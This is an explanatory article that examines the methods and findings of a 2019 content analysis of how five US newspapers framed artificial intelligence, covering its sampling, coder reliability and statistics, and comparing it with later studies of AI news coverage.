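# "Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers" (2019): what Chuan, Tsai and Cho measured and found

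## The study and its idea of a news frame

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* is a 2019 paper by Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho, all of the School of Communication at the University of Miami. It reports a content analysis, a method in which coders sort texts into defined categories so that researchers can count them. The authors analyzed 399 articles mentioning artificial intelligence that five US newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. They asked which topics were most prevalent in major newspapers' coverage of AI and how those newspapers framed it.

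According to the abstract, business and technology were the main topics. Articles discussed the benefits of AI more often than its risks, but generally discussed the risks more specifically. They more often presented AI through a single event or example than in its general context, and focused more often on consequences for society than on individuals. In the conclusion, Chuan, Tsai and Cho add that most articles raised ethical questions only in general terms.

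The paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and its authors came from both computing and communication. Chuan, of the Department of Cinema and Interactive Media, has a doctorate in computer science and two degrees in electrical engineering, according to the University of Miami, and does research on artificial intelligence and the computer analysis of music. Tsai and Cho were in the Department of Strategic Communication. The study used a social science method in which people, rather than software, read and classified the articles. Chuan returned to the subject in 2023 with "A critical review of news framing of artificial intelligence", a chapter in Lindgren's *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*.

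### The gap the authors saw

Americans were already uneasy about AI when the study began. Chuan and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which people were more worried than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs, and 76% feared that robotics and AI would increase inequality. Few people encounter a new technology first-hand, so much of what they know about it comes from the press. People may also form feelings about it before weighing any evidence, which would make early coverage matter more. Chuan and colleagues say they do not assume that coverage causes opinion, only that it may influence it.

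Chuan, Tsai and Cho found little existing data on the content of news coverage of AI. The exception they name is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), in which Fast and Horvitz searched 30 years of the New York Times, more than three million articles, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000 paragraphs, and three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each one. The workers used five-point scales to rate how closely the paragraph related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed, such as better healthcare or the loss of jobs.

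Fast and Horvitz then averaged the ratings and grouped the paragraphs by article. Over the whole period, they found roughly two to three times as much optimistic coverage as pessimistic. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and concerns about ethics and jobs had also risen.

The labels for hopes and concerns were fairly loose, because a paragraph received a label if even one of three workers voted for it. When the researchers checked this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labelled paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes removed the false labels but lost 41% of the true ones. Many of the concerns had so few examples (231 mentions of losing control in thirty years) that the researchers chose to accept some false labels rather than lose true ones.

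Chuan and colleagues objected that this work covered only one newspaper and was not based on a theory of framing. They do not elaborate on the second objection, but it might apply to how the work was done. Fast and Horvitz drew their list of hopes and concerns from two projects in which AI researchers had considered the long-term effects of their field, rather than from research on how journalists write. They also had workers judge each paragraph on its own. This is a sensible way to find a stated fear, since workers given a whole article would too often miss the passage, but it is much less useful for learning how the article presents that fear. An article counts as expressing a concern if one paragraph does, whether the rest develops that concern or dismisses it.

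Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion over decades. They checked one trend, the fear of losing control, against posts on the discussion site Reddit, and found it there too. Chuan and colleagues instead wanted to know how the press presents AI to its readers, so they needed an account of what presenting involves.

### What a frame is

Chuan, Tsai and Cho took their definition of a frame from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), Entman wrote that to frame something is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient in a text. Doing so promotes a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy, though not necessarily all four. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers can make information more salient by placing it prominently,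 repeating it, or tying it to symbols that readers already know.

Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reports using this frame presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side. Reports can do this without making false statements, because the frame depends on which facts they emphasize and which they leave out. Entman argues that the omissions may guide an audience as much as the inclusions.

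Entman shows how strong the effect can be with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters instead described the same certain option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

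Salience depends on the reader as well as the text, so, as Entman points out, finding a frame in an article does not show that it influenced anybody. Chuan and colleagues are similarly cautious about cause and effect. Their study can describe what newspapers printed, but it has no measurements of readers.

Entman's definition does not specify what a coder should record, so Chuan, Tsai and Cho followed the distinction between topics and frames in Strekalova's 2015 content analysis of US newspaper coverage of medical nanotechnology. A topic is the issue or event an article is about, and a frame is the perspective from which the article presents it. Two newspapers could therefore cover the same topic but frame it in opposite ways. A single article can also have several topics and several frames.

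### One product launch, told two ways

In an invented example, a company launches an AI program that answers customers' telephone calls. One newspaper treats the launch as a success for the company. It describes the event, lets the chief executive tell the story of founding the firm, and notes that the program should cut clients' costs by 30%. A second newspaper treats the launch as a threat to jobs. It gives the event one paragraph and then covers the call-centre industry, citing an economist's estimate that 40,000 people in the state could lose their work within five years and describing the legislature's debate about retraining them.

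The coder chooses topics from a fixed list: business and economy, the development and use of technology, politics and policy, education, entertainment, science fiction, ethics, and threat. The coder records every topic the article discusses and identifies the main, or dominant, one. Business and economy is the obvious dominant topic for the first article. It could also be the dominant topic of the second, with politics and policy as a further topic. The two articles would then share a dominant topic but differ in their frames, as they should under the theory. But a coder could reasonably choose threat as the second article's dominant topic, and threat seems more like a perspective than a subject. Some of what counts as framing under Strekalova's distinction can therefore end up in the count of topics, and the paper gives no rule for deciding such cases.

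**Benefits and risks.** The coder records whether the article mentions any listed benefit or risk of AI, and which types. The benefits are economic gain, improvements to human life and well-being, and reductions in human bias or social inequality. The risks are loss of jobs, bias built into the technology, privacy, misuse, AI running out of control, unforeseeable dangers, ethical concerns, and the technology's shortcomings. For the first article, the coder records an economic benefit and no risk. For the second, the coder records loss of jobs. If the second article also mentions in passing that companies will save money, the coder adds an economic benefit and counts the article as covering both.

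The coder also rates **specificity**, meaning how concretely an article discusses each benefit or risk it mentions, on a three-point scale. An estimate of 40,000 jobs lost within five years should rate high, while a remark that AI might one day put people out of work should rate low. Likewise, a 30% saving should rate higher than a promise to transform business. Chuan and colleagues do not say what an article must contain to earn each rating, so it is hard to tell what belongs in the middle of the scale.

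**Valence** is the article's overall tone, coded as positive, negative or mixed. The success story is positive and the jobs story negative. Valence can differ from what the benefit and risk codes suggest. If a union official objected to the program in one sentence of the success story, the article would mention a risk, but its tone would still be positive. The paper lists no neutral code, so a five-line notice that the program is now on sale has no obvious place.

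Episodic framing presents an issue through a single event or example, and thematic framing presents it through its general context. The first article is episodic, since coverage of a press conference for an AI product is one of the paper's own examples of episodic framing. The second is thematic because it uses the launch to introduce a change across an industry. Articles that mix the two go in a middle category. *Teen Fled Danger into the Arms of Death*, a study of how Australian news media framed violence against women, suggests that the choice of frame can direct blame either at individuals or at broader cultural and systemic causes.

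**Personal or societal framing.** Personal framing presents effects through individuals' opinions and experiences, or through what happened to them. Societal framing presents effects as consequences for society as a whole, including policy and public opinion. The chief executive's story makes the first article personal, and the statewide estimate and the legislature's debate make the second societal. Articles that give both equal attention again go in a middle category.

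These last two dimensions are separate judgments, although in the example the episodic article is also the personal one. A report on one legislative hearing about AI and employment is episodic, because it covers a single event, and societal, because the event concerns policy. Episodic and societal framing can therefore each be the more common choice in its dimension, as the abstract reports.

The coders also noted whom each article cited, including business people, politicians, scientists, celebrities and ordinary people. The first newspaper relies on the company, while the second cites an economist and some legislators.

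These codes capture a good deal of the difference between the two articles, but they are narrower than the definition Chuan and colleagues quote. Entman's definition includes causes and remedies, and none of the dimensions records whom an article holds responsible or what it recommends. The second newspaper's interest in retraining would be coded only under the topic of politics and policy. The benefit and risk codes also don't measure salience. Entman complained in 1993 that in content analysis "coders simply tote up all messages they judge as positive and negative" and neglect how prominent each one is. The 2019 scheme counts a danger as one mention of a risk whether it fills the opening paragraph or gets half a sentence near the end. The specificity rating helps somewhat, because half a sentence seldom has room for detail, but it measures how concrete a passage is, not how likely a reader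 is to notice it.

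## Which articles were sampled and how they were coded

Chuan and colleagues searched the news databases LexisNexis Academic and ProQuest for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in five of what they call the most widely read daily newspapers: USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. The search covered January 2009 to September 16, 2018. They started in 2009 because Fast and Horvitz had seen coverage of AI grow sharply from that year. They drew their 399 articles from the results.

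People did all of the coding in the 2019 study, and Chuan, Tsai and Cho took the list of topics from earlier research. Several other studies of AI news use topic modelling, in which software groups texts by shared vocabulary and a researcher then names the groups. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, therefore list the 2019 study apart from the computational work. They call it "qualitative", which is a loose description because nearly all of its results are counts and percentages.

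### The pool of articles

Chuan, Tsai and Cho report finding 2,485 articles and give a count for each newspaper. They do not say how many articles from each newspaper were in the sample, so the last column below is calculated from their rule of sampling in proportion to each newspaper's output.

| Newspaper | Articles found | Share of the five counts | Expected in a sample of 399 |
|---|---|---|---|
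| New York Times | 1,475 | 67% | 266 |
| USA Today | 293 | 13% | 53 |
| Los Angeles Times | 274 | 12% | 49 |
| Washington Post | 155 | 7% | 28 |
| New York Post | 14 | 1% | 3 |

The five counts add up to 2,211, which is 274 less than the printed total of 2,485. The Los Angeles Times count is also 274, so the authors most likely counted that newspaper twice. A misprint in another newspaper's count could leave the same gap, but only if it was wrong by exactly 274. Double counting would be harmless if it affected only the printed total. But if the duplicates were in the pool when the authors drew their sample, the Los Angeles Times would have supplied about 88 articles instead of 49.

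The New York Times supplied most of the articles on either total, with 67% of 2,211 or 59% of 2,485. This is awkward because Chuan, Tsai and Cho had faulted Fast and Horvitz for relying on that newspaper alone. Their own sample is still an improvement, with perhaps 130 articles from other newspapers. But they report every result for the five newspapers together, so readers cannot tell whether any pattern holds outside the Times.

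Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, list the study among several large ones that draw mainly on the New York Times. They object that the broader public tends to get its news from free websites rather than from quality newspapers behind a paywall. They instead used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that need no subscription, which excluded the New York Times and the Washington Post. USA Today and the New York Post qualified, but together they make up only about a seventh of the 2019 pool. Ryazanov and colleagues accept that the paywalled newspapers could be considered equally or more influential in high-level debate about AI. The 2019 sample is probably a better guide to what policymakers were reading than to what most Americans saw.

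The sample omits the Wall Street Journal, one of the country's largest dailies, and the authors don't explain why. Piper and Pearman found 1,112 articles about AI in the Journal between January 2022 and September 2024, and 721 in the New York Times. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied three newspapers over one year and took 100 of their 208 articles from the Journal. Both studies cover later years, but including a business newspaper with that much AI coverage would probably have tilted the 2019 study's sample further towards business.

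These later counts also make the Washington Post's figure look odd. In both studies, the Post published about four AI articles for every five in the New York Times, but in the 2019 pool the ratio is roughly one to ten. Perhaps the Post started covering AI later, or the Times had far more passing mentions of AI, which the later studies excluded. What the databases held could also explain this gap and the New York Post's 14 articles in almost ten years. Chuan, Tsai and Cho do not say which database supplied which newspaper.

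### Sampling in proportion

Chuan, Tsai and Cho grouped the articles by newspaper and year and sampled at random within each group. They took articles from each newspaper and each year in proportion to its share of the total, so every article had about the same chance of selection, roughly one in six.

This design makes sense because a percentage in the sample directly estimates the percentage in the pool, without weighting, and years with more coverage count for more, since readers saw more of it. With 399 articles, the random error in an overall percentage is at most about five percentage points either way.

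The cost appears when someone wants to compare years. The authors do not print the number of articles sampled from each year, but their other figures reveal it. They report, for example, that business was the dominant topic of 51 articles in 2017, or 41.5%, which means that the year had 123 articles. The same division for the other years gives these totals:

| 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
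|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 67 | 123 | 142 |

These add up to 399, which is a good sign that the reconstruction is right. The figures for the whole period fit less well. Chuan, Tsai and Cho report that the 143 articles mainly about business were 35.1% of the total, which implies a total of about 407, and two of their statistical tests use 398 articles. Neither discrepancy changes a percentage by as much as one point.

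About 83% of the sampled articles are from 2016 to 2018, and 2018 has the most even though the search stopped in mid-September. Another 43 articles are from 2009 to 2014.

Trends before 2015 therefore rest on very few articles. Entertainment was the leading topic in 2010 and 2011, with two of the six articles in each year. The share of articles mainly about business rose from 25% in 2013 to 60% in 2014, but this was an increase from two articles to six. Chuan and colleagues also report that newspapers cited scientific institutions more often between 2009 and 2012 than later, a comparison that depends on 25 articles. They acknowledge that there were very few articles before 2015, but they chart topics as yearly percentages, so a point based on four articles looks the same as one based on 142.

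Chuan, Tsai and Cho could have sampled the early years more heavily and then weighted the results. If they selected about one article in six, the 43 early articles represent some 240 to 270, few enough to read in full. Coding them all would have added about 200 articles, increasing the work by half, for years that hardly affect the overall picture. Their choice is understandable, but it makes the study mainly a description of 2016 to 2018, with little evidence about earlier years.

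Comparisons between newspapers have the same problem, since two or three articles cannot show how the New York Post covered AI.

### What the search phrase let in and left out

A search for "artificial intelligence" misses articles about AI that never use the phrase and returns articles that use it but are about something else.

The pool would miss a report on software that helps judges set bail if the journalist wrote only "algorithm", or a report on a medical system if the journalist wrote only "machine learning". It is hard to know how many such articles there were. Ryazanov and colleagues included "machine learning" as a search term and found it redundant, which is somewhat reassuring. But their articles date from 2022 and 2023, when "AI" had become the common name for many systems, and they searched for "AI" rather than "artificial intelligence". A journalist in 2012 might more easily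 have written about machine learning without calling it artificial intelligence. If the missing articles were more often about the faults of particular systems, such as a biased algorithm, the study would undercount those risks.

Passing mentions are probably the more serious problem, because the coders classified whole articles. If a newspaper profiled the founder of a clothing company and mentioned once that the company uses AI to predict demand, the coder would record business as the dominant topic, a positive tone, and episodic and personal framing. Those codes would be correct for the article but would reveal almost nothing about how the newspaper presents AI. Chuan, Tsai and Cho describe no step for removing such articles.

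Later researchers have usually added one. Piper and Pearman retrieved 48,201 articles from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, then tried four ways of having a language model, GPT-4o, pick out those that were really about AI:

- asking whether AI was the "main character" of the article, or something that people in it acted on or held opinions about;
- checking for AI in the first five sentences;
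- counting the mentions of AI;
- asking for the article's three central topics and checking whether AI was one of them.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho tested each filtering method on 100 articles they had labelled by hand. Asking for three topics worked best, with an F1 score of 0.85. F1 penalizes both wrong inclusions and wrong omissions, and a perfect filter scores 1. This method kept 8,924 articles, or about 19%.

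Piper and Pearman's result shows that many articles matching a search term may not be about AI, but it does not imply that four fifths of the 2019 sample was irrelevant. They also searched for the letters "AI", which brought in false matches such as "Air India", and their articles come from a period when far more people were mentioning AI in passing.

Vicsek and colleagues used a simpler filter, keeping only articles that ProQuest listed with artificial intelligence as a main subject and that dealt with it in the title or first paragraph. ProQuest was one of the databases used in the 2019 study, so a similar filter may have been available then. Ryazanov and colleagues avoided much of the problem by analyzing the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI instead of whole articles, so an article with one passing mention contributed only one sentence. But this leaves out the surrounding argument, which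 is much of what framing researchers want to capture.

### Three coders and an average of 0.8

Three trained graduate students in communication coded the articles. To measure intercoder reliability, the degree to which independent coders give the same text the same code, Chuan, Tsai and Cho picked 40 articles at random from the sample. They report an average of 0.8 on an index that Perreault and Leigh developed for marketing research in *Reliability of Nominal Data Based on Qualitative Judgments* (1989).

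The index starts from the share of decisions on which two coders agree and adjusts it for the number of categories they could choose from. Muñoz Leiva, Montoro Ríos and Luque Martínez (2006), in *Assessment of Interjudge Reliability in the Open-Ended Questions Coding Process*, give the formula. With A for the share of agreement and K for the number of categories, it is:

index = √[(A − 1/K) × K/(K − 1)]

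If A is below 1/K, which is the agreement that coders would reach by choosing evenly at random, the index is 0.

For a yes-or-no code, such as whether an article mentions privacy, K is 2. An index of 0.8 then requires A to be 0.82, meaning the coders agree on 82% of articles. This follows if 0.8 is read as the share of articles that a typical coder can judge consistently. Two coders would both do so for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the articles. On the other 36% they would agree half the time by chance, which adds 18 percentage points. *The Perreault-Leigh Agreement Coefficient is Problematic* (2014), a blog critique, objects that the index describes a typical coder, not agreement between coders, and that two coders could each judge consistently and still choose different categories.

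High agreement between coders can mean very little when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each pick 10 articles out of 100 at random and mark them as mentioning privacy. On average, they will both mark one article and both leave 81 unmarked, so they will agree on 82. Chance alone would therefore give them a reliability index of 0.8.

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) include an example with the same proportions in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*. It scores 0.00 on Cohen's kappa, a common index that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category.

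Kappa isn't necessarily more accurate, because it assumes that coders guess a great deal, and they may guess much less. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested seven indices on a task with known answers, in which more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. True reliability averaged 0.56. Perreault and Leigh's index averaged 0.73, about 17 points too high, and kappa averaged 0.24, about 32 points too low. Plain percentage agreement was 13 points too high but tracked true reliability best. Judging bars is very different from judging the tone of a newspaper article, so the 2019 figure can't be corrected by subtracting 17 points, but it is more likely to be too high than too low.

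The index is also more lenient when there are more categories. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 76% agreement for a three-way code such as valence, but to about 69% for the dominant topic, which has eight categories. That means the coders disagreed on nearly a third of the articles when coding the topic. In both cases, the index is higher than the raw agreement even though it adjusts for chance. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, call this a paradox, since removing lucky agreement should lower a score. They rank the index among the most lenient available.

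The formula is for two coders, but Chuan, Tsai and Cho had three and do not say how they combined the three sets of codes. When Muñoz Leiva and colleagues applied the formula to their own survey data, it gave an average of 0.75 for pairs of coders but 0.65 when three coders all had to agree. If the 2019 figure required all three to agree, the coding was better than 0.8 suggests.

The reliability test used 40 articles, a small number but not unusually so. Lombard and colleagues recommend at least 50 items or 10% of the sample, and the test met only the 10% threshold. For a risk that appears in a tenth of articles, a test of 40 would include about four examples.

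A bigger problem is that Chuan, Tsai and Cho report only one average reliability figure for all their codes. The coders made about 30 decisions per article, plus the specificity ratings, if each listed topic, risk, benefit and type of source counts as a yes-or-no decision. Lombard and colleagues advise against judging a study by an overall figure, because it can hide unreliable codes, and ask researchers to report reliability for each variable. Of 137 content analyses from the 1990s that reported any reliability, 59% gave no figure for a specific variable.

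The paper gives an average of 0.8 but no figures for individual codes, so a reader cannot identify the weak ones or discount the findings that depend on them. Every code could have scored 0.8, or half could have scored 0.95 and half 0.65. On a yes-or-no code, 0.65 corresponds to only 71% agreement. Coders probably found it easy to see whether an article cited a scientist, and harder to rate specificity or to separate "misuse" from "ethical concerns".

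## Whether benefits outweighed risks

Chuan and colleagues report that 211 of the 399 articles (52.9%) mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 190 (47.6%) mentioned at least one risk. This 21-article gap is the basis for the abstract's statement that newspapers discussed benefits more often than risks. The gap shrinks later in the paper, when they sort the same articles into four groups.

| The article mentioned | Articles | Share |
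|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 96 | 24.1% |
| Risks only | 89 | 22.3% |
| Both | 99 | 24.8% |
| Neither | 115 | 28.8% |

Adding the 99 articles in the "both" group to each side gives 195 articles that mentioned a benefit and 188 that mentioned a risk, a lead of only seven. The paper does not explain why these counts differ from its larger totals of 211 and 190. The counts for the four groups are probably more reliable, because they add up to 399 and exactly match the paper's breakdown by topic. With 99 articles mentioning both, the larger totals would leave 97 that mentioned neither, but the paper puts 115 in that group.

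Neither lead is big enough to rule out chance. McNemar's test, which Chuan and colleagues did not run, suits this kind of data. It ignores articles that mention both or neither, since they favour neither side, and asks whether the others split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

(96 − 89)² / (96 + 89) = 49/185 ≈ 0.26

If benefits and risks were equally common in the newspapers, samples like this one would show a gap at least this large about 60% of the time (p ≈ 0.6). If 115 articles still mentioned neither, the larger totals imply 94 articles with benefits only and 73 with risks only. The statistic then rises to about 2.6 (p ≈ 0.1), which is still not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

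On the four-way split, benefits lead by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points behind to 8 points ahead. A modest lead for either benefits or risks is quite possible, so this doesn't prove a tie. It would have been more accurate to write that the two appeared about equally often.

The largest group mentioned neither. Many of these articles may have referred to AI only in passing.

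### Why the chart of types looks more lopsided

Chuan and colleagues also write that benefits "were used much more often to frame AI topics than risks". They base this on a bar chart of how many articles mentioned each type of benefit and risk. Economic benefits and improvements to human life or well-being were mentioned most often. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, job loss, and privacy.

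The bars don't compare benefits and risks fairly, because the coding scheme has three types of benefit and at least eight types of risk. (The results also mention a ninth, a threat to human existence, which is missing from the list of codes.) An article about higher profits and one about lower costs both add to the economic bar, while articles about privacy and misuse add to separate bars. Suppose 200 articles each mentioned one benefit, another 200 each mentioned one risk, and the types on each side were equally common. Each benefit would have a bar of about 67 articles and each of eight risks a bar of 25, even though equal numbers of articles mentioned benefits and risks.

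### Which risks were discussed concretely

In the abstract, Chuan, Tsai and Cho also claim that articles generally discussed risks more specifically than benefits. The five risks with the highest average ratings were misuse, ethical problems, loss of jobs, privacy and shortcomings of the technology. All five scored higher than any of the three benefits. Threats to human existence, AI running out of control and unforeseeable dangers scored relatively low.

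The result therefore holds only for some risks. This makes sense, since a journalist can describe a faulty product or a leak of personal data in detail but has much less to report about a catastrophe that has not happened.

The ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there were about three times as many types of risk as of benefit, which gave risks more chances to reach the top. If nine risks and three benefits were ranked at random, risks would take all of the top five places about one time in six. The paper's chart includes confidence intervals, but Chuan and colleagues report no test of the difference. Specificity was also probably one of the harder codes to apply consistently.

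*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) reports a similar pattern in the New York Times and the Washington Post, with more examples and metaphors in negative coverage of AI and automation. This offers some support, although the paper describes the pattern without measuring it.

### Business articles and the rest

Business and economy was the dominant topic of 143 articles, followed by science and technology with 96, politics and policy with 49, and threat with 34. The paper's percentages for the first three are slightly low, implying a total of about 407 articles instead of 399.

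The authors' breakdown by topic is more informative than the overall totals. The table below combines the smaller topics.

| Dominant topic | Benefits only | Risks only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 51 | 15 | 31 | 46 | 143 |
| Science and technology | 24 | 23 | 29 | 20 | 96 |
| Politics and policy | 6 | 16 | 8 | 19 | 49 |
| Threat | 0 | 13 | 17 | 4 | 34 |
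| All others | 15 | 22 | 14 | 26 | 77 |

Among business articles, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 mentioned only risks. Among all other articles, 45 mentioned only benefits and 74 mentioned only risks. The difference is statistically significant in both groups (McNemar's test, p < 0.001 for business and p ≈ 0.008 for the rest). The full sample is nearly tied because these opposite differences almost cancel out.

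However, part of the lead for risks outside business comes from how the topics and risks were defined. An article mainly about a threat from AI will almost always mention a risk, and "ethical concerns" is itself on the list of risks. Business coverage leaned towards benefits, but without the articles mainly about threat or ethics, the remaining non-business articles were close to evenly split, with risks ahead 49 to 42.

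The four threat articles with neither a risk nor a benefit are puzzling. Perhaps the threat they described did not come from AI, or the coders judged topics and risks by different standards.

Chuan and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether mentions of risks and benefits varied with the topic. The test compares each count with the one expected if topic made no difference. Business articles made up 143 of the 399, and 96 of the 399 mentioned only benefits, so the expected number of business articles with benefits only is 143 × 96/399, or 34.4. The actual number was 51. To judge the size of that excess, the authors calculated a standardised residual, which divides it by the square root of the expected count:

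(51 − 34.4) / √34.4 ≈ 2.8

Residuals above about 2 or below about −2 stand out. Far fewer business articles than expected discussed only risks (residual −3.0). No threat articles discussed only benefits, although 8.2 were expected (residual −2.9).

The overall test was highly significant, but 16 of the 36 cells had expected counts below five. A common rule of thumb allows this in at most a fifth of cells, because the test becomes unreliable beyond that. All 16 belong to four minor categories: science fiction, entertainment, education and "other". Repeating the test without them, on the remaining 347 articles, gives a chi-square of about 63 with 12 degrees of freedom, still far more than chance would produce. So the main result holds, but the findings about the minor topics are shaky. For example, the paper's statement that science fiction articles tended to mention only risks is based on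 seven articles.

The study coded business as a topic, and almost a third of the articles mainly about it mentioned neither a benefit nor a risk. Later summaries sometimes overstate what the prominence of business shows. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes the study's dominant frame as "one of productivity and profit", but the coding scheme had no such frame.

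### Sources and tone

Newspapers cited people from companies in 258 articles (64.7%), scientists in 116 (29.1%) and experts from outside science, such as ethicists, in 94 (23.6%). An article could cite several kinds of source. Newspapers seldom cited politicians and officials, but cited them increasingly often from 2015.

British coverage also leaned towards industry. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 analysis by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, in which nearly 60% of UK articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

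Chuan and colleagues do not compare the sources an article cited with the benefits and risks it mentioned, though relying on companies for information might well make coverage more favourable. Vicsek and colleagues made a similar comparison. They recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and whether the article emphasised AI's benefits or its costs more, including risks and shortcomings among the costs.

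| Sources cited | Articles | Benefits dominant | Costs dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This pattern does not show that the sources caused the tone. A short report on a product launch will probably quote the developer and be favourable anyway, while a journalist investigating a harmful system will look for critics. Journalists could also be critical without quoting a critic. Vicsek and colleagues found journalists giving their own negative opinions in the articles that cited only people with a stake but emphasised costs.

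They also counted university researchers as having a stake when those researchers discussed AI they were developing. The "scientist" category in the 2019 figures does not separate independent experts from people describing their own systems, so the 29.1% of articles that cited scientists did not necessarily contain an outside view.

Chuan and colleagues report that the few articles before 2015 were mostly positive or mixed in overall tone, and that negative articles became more numerous as coverage grew, especially in 2018. They plot numbers of articles rather than their shares, so some of this increase reflects more coverage. But the 2018 sample was only about 15% larger than the 2017 sample, so a marked rise in negative articles that year would suggest that their share was growing too.

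### How later coverage compares

Ryazanov and colleagues list the 2019 study among the majority of studies that found an overall positive framing of AI, but its counts don't support a claim that strong. The description fits the wider literature better. Nielsen reports that Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI news and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them.

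Cools and colleagues also found more optimism than pessimism. They read 1,039 articles about AI and automation published in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020, and identified ten frames on a scale from utopian to dystopian. The three most prominent were "helping hand" (technology assists people), "shortcoming" and "conflict". The last two are negative, so the finding of more optimism depends on how one adds up the frames.

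Several researchers have since found that coverage became more critical. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to analyze 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, published between January 2010 and May 2021. They searched for words linked to four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. They report that 54.9% of articles referred to at least one. (The number printed beside this, 1,761, would be 56.8%, so one of the two is wrong.)

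Comparing this with the 47.6% from 2019 doesn't show that risks had become more common, because the two studies used different methods. Nguyen and Hekman looked for fewer kinds of risk, but they required AI to appear in the title or summary, or at least twice in the text, which would have removed many passing mentions. A word search can also count "privacy" or "racism" where a human coder would see no risk from AI. Nguyen and Hekman's evidence of change comes from applying one method throughout the period, which showed increases in both references to risks and negative language. The New York Times, which dominates the 2019 sample, had the most negative average tone of the four outlets, while Wired and Gizmodo were slightly positive.

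The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems to have brought a further shift. Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from 18 free news sites in the six months before and after the release. They used software that recognises the kind of situation a word refers to ("warn", for example, indicates a warning). The share of articles whose sentences on AI included language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

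An article can use language about danger without presenting AI as the source, as when it describes AI detecting fraud. Two annotators therefore read 200 sentences containing such language from each period. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The increase is hard to dismiss because both annotators found that the share roughly doubled. Some of it could still come from the mix of outlets, because Fox News and the Indian sites published very little about AI in the first six months.

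Vicsek and colleagues studied articles from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Benefits were dominant in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, which resembles the result in the 2019 abstract. But the lead for benefits comes entirely from the Wall Street Journal, which the 2019 sample left out. Benefits were dominant in 58% of the Journal's articles and costs in 27%. Costs led in the New York Times, by 43% to 38%, and in the Washington Post, by 50% to 29%. In those two newspapers combined, costs were dominant in 50 of 108 articles and benefits in 37.

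This might mean that the two newspapers had become more critical since 2018, but the measures differ too much to be sure. Vicsek and colleagues judged which side an article emphasised, while Chuan and colleagues recorded whether it mentioned each side. In both studies, articles mentioned benefits about as often as risks or costs. Across all three of Vicsek's newspapers, 18% of articles mentioned only benefits and 15% only costs.

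The kinds of risk are a little easier to compare. Shortcomings of the technology were among the most common in both studies, and Vicsek and colleagues found them in 53% of articles. Job loss was one of the leading risks in the 2019 study, but only five of Vicsek and colleagues' 208 articles mentioned massive job losses. That category is narrower than the 2019 study's code for job loss, which did not require the losses to be massive.

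More recent evidence suggests that critical coverage has continued. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times and two foreign newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023. Magalhães and Smit found that journalists often presented AI as inevitable but its course as uncertain. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), an article on a public relations news site, reports a count by the media-monitoring company CARMA of 3,481 articles from the third quarter of 2026. A commercial count like this is a rough guide at best, but fear exceeded excitement for the first time in the company's figures, by 38% to 32%.

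Unlike the other studies, Piper and Pearman compared articles about AI with articles about other subjects. They used two language models to classify AI's portrayal as positive, neutral or negative in articles from January 2022 to September 2024. The North American outlets were the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, the Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. About 33.1% of the AI articles in these outlets were negative, and the coefficients that Piper and Pearman print imply that about 25% were positive.

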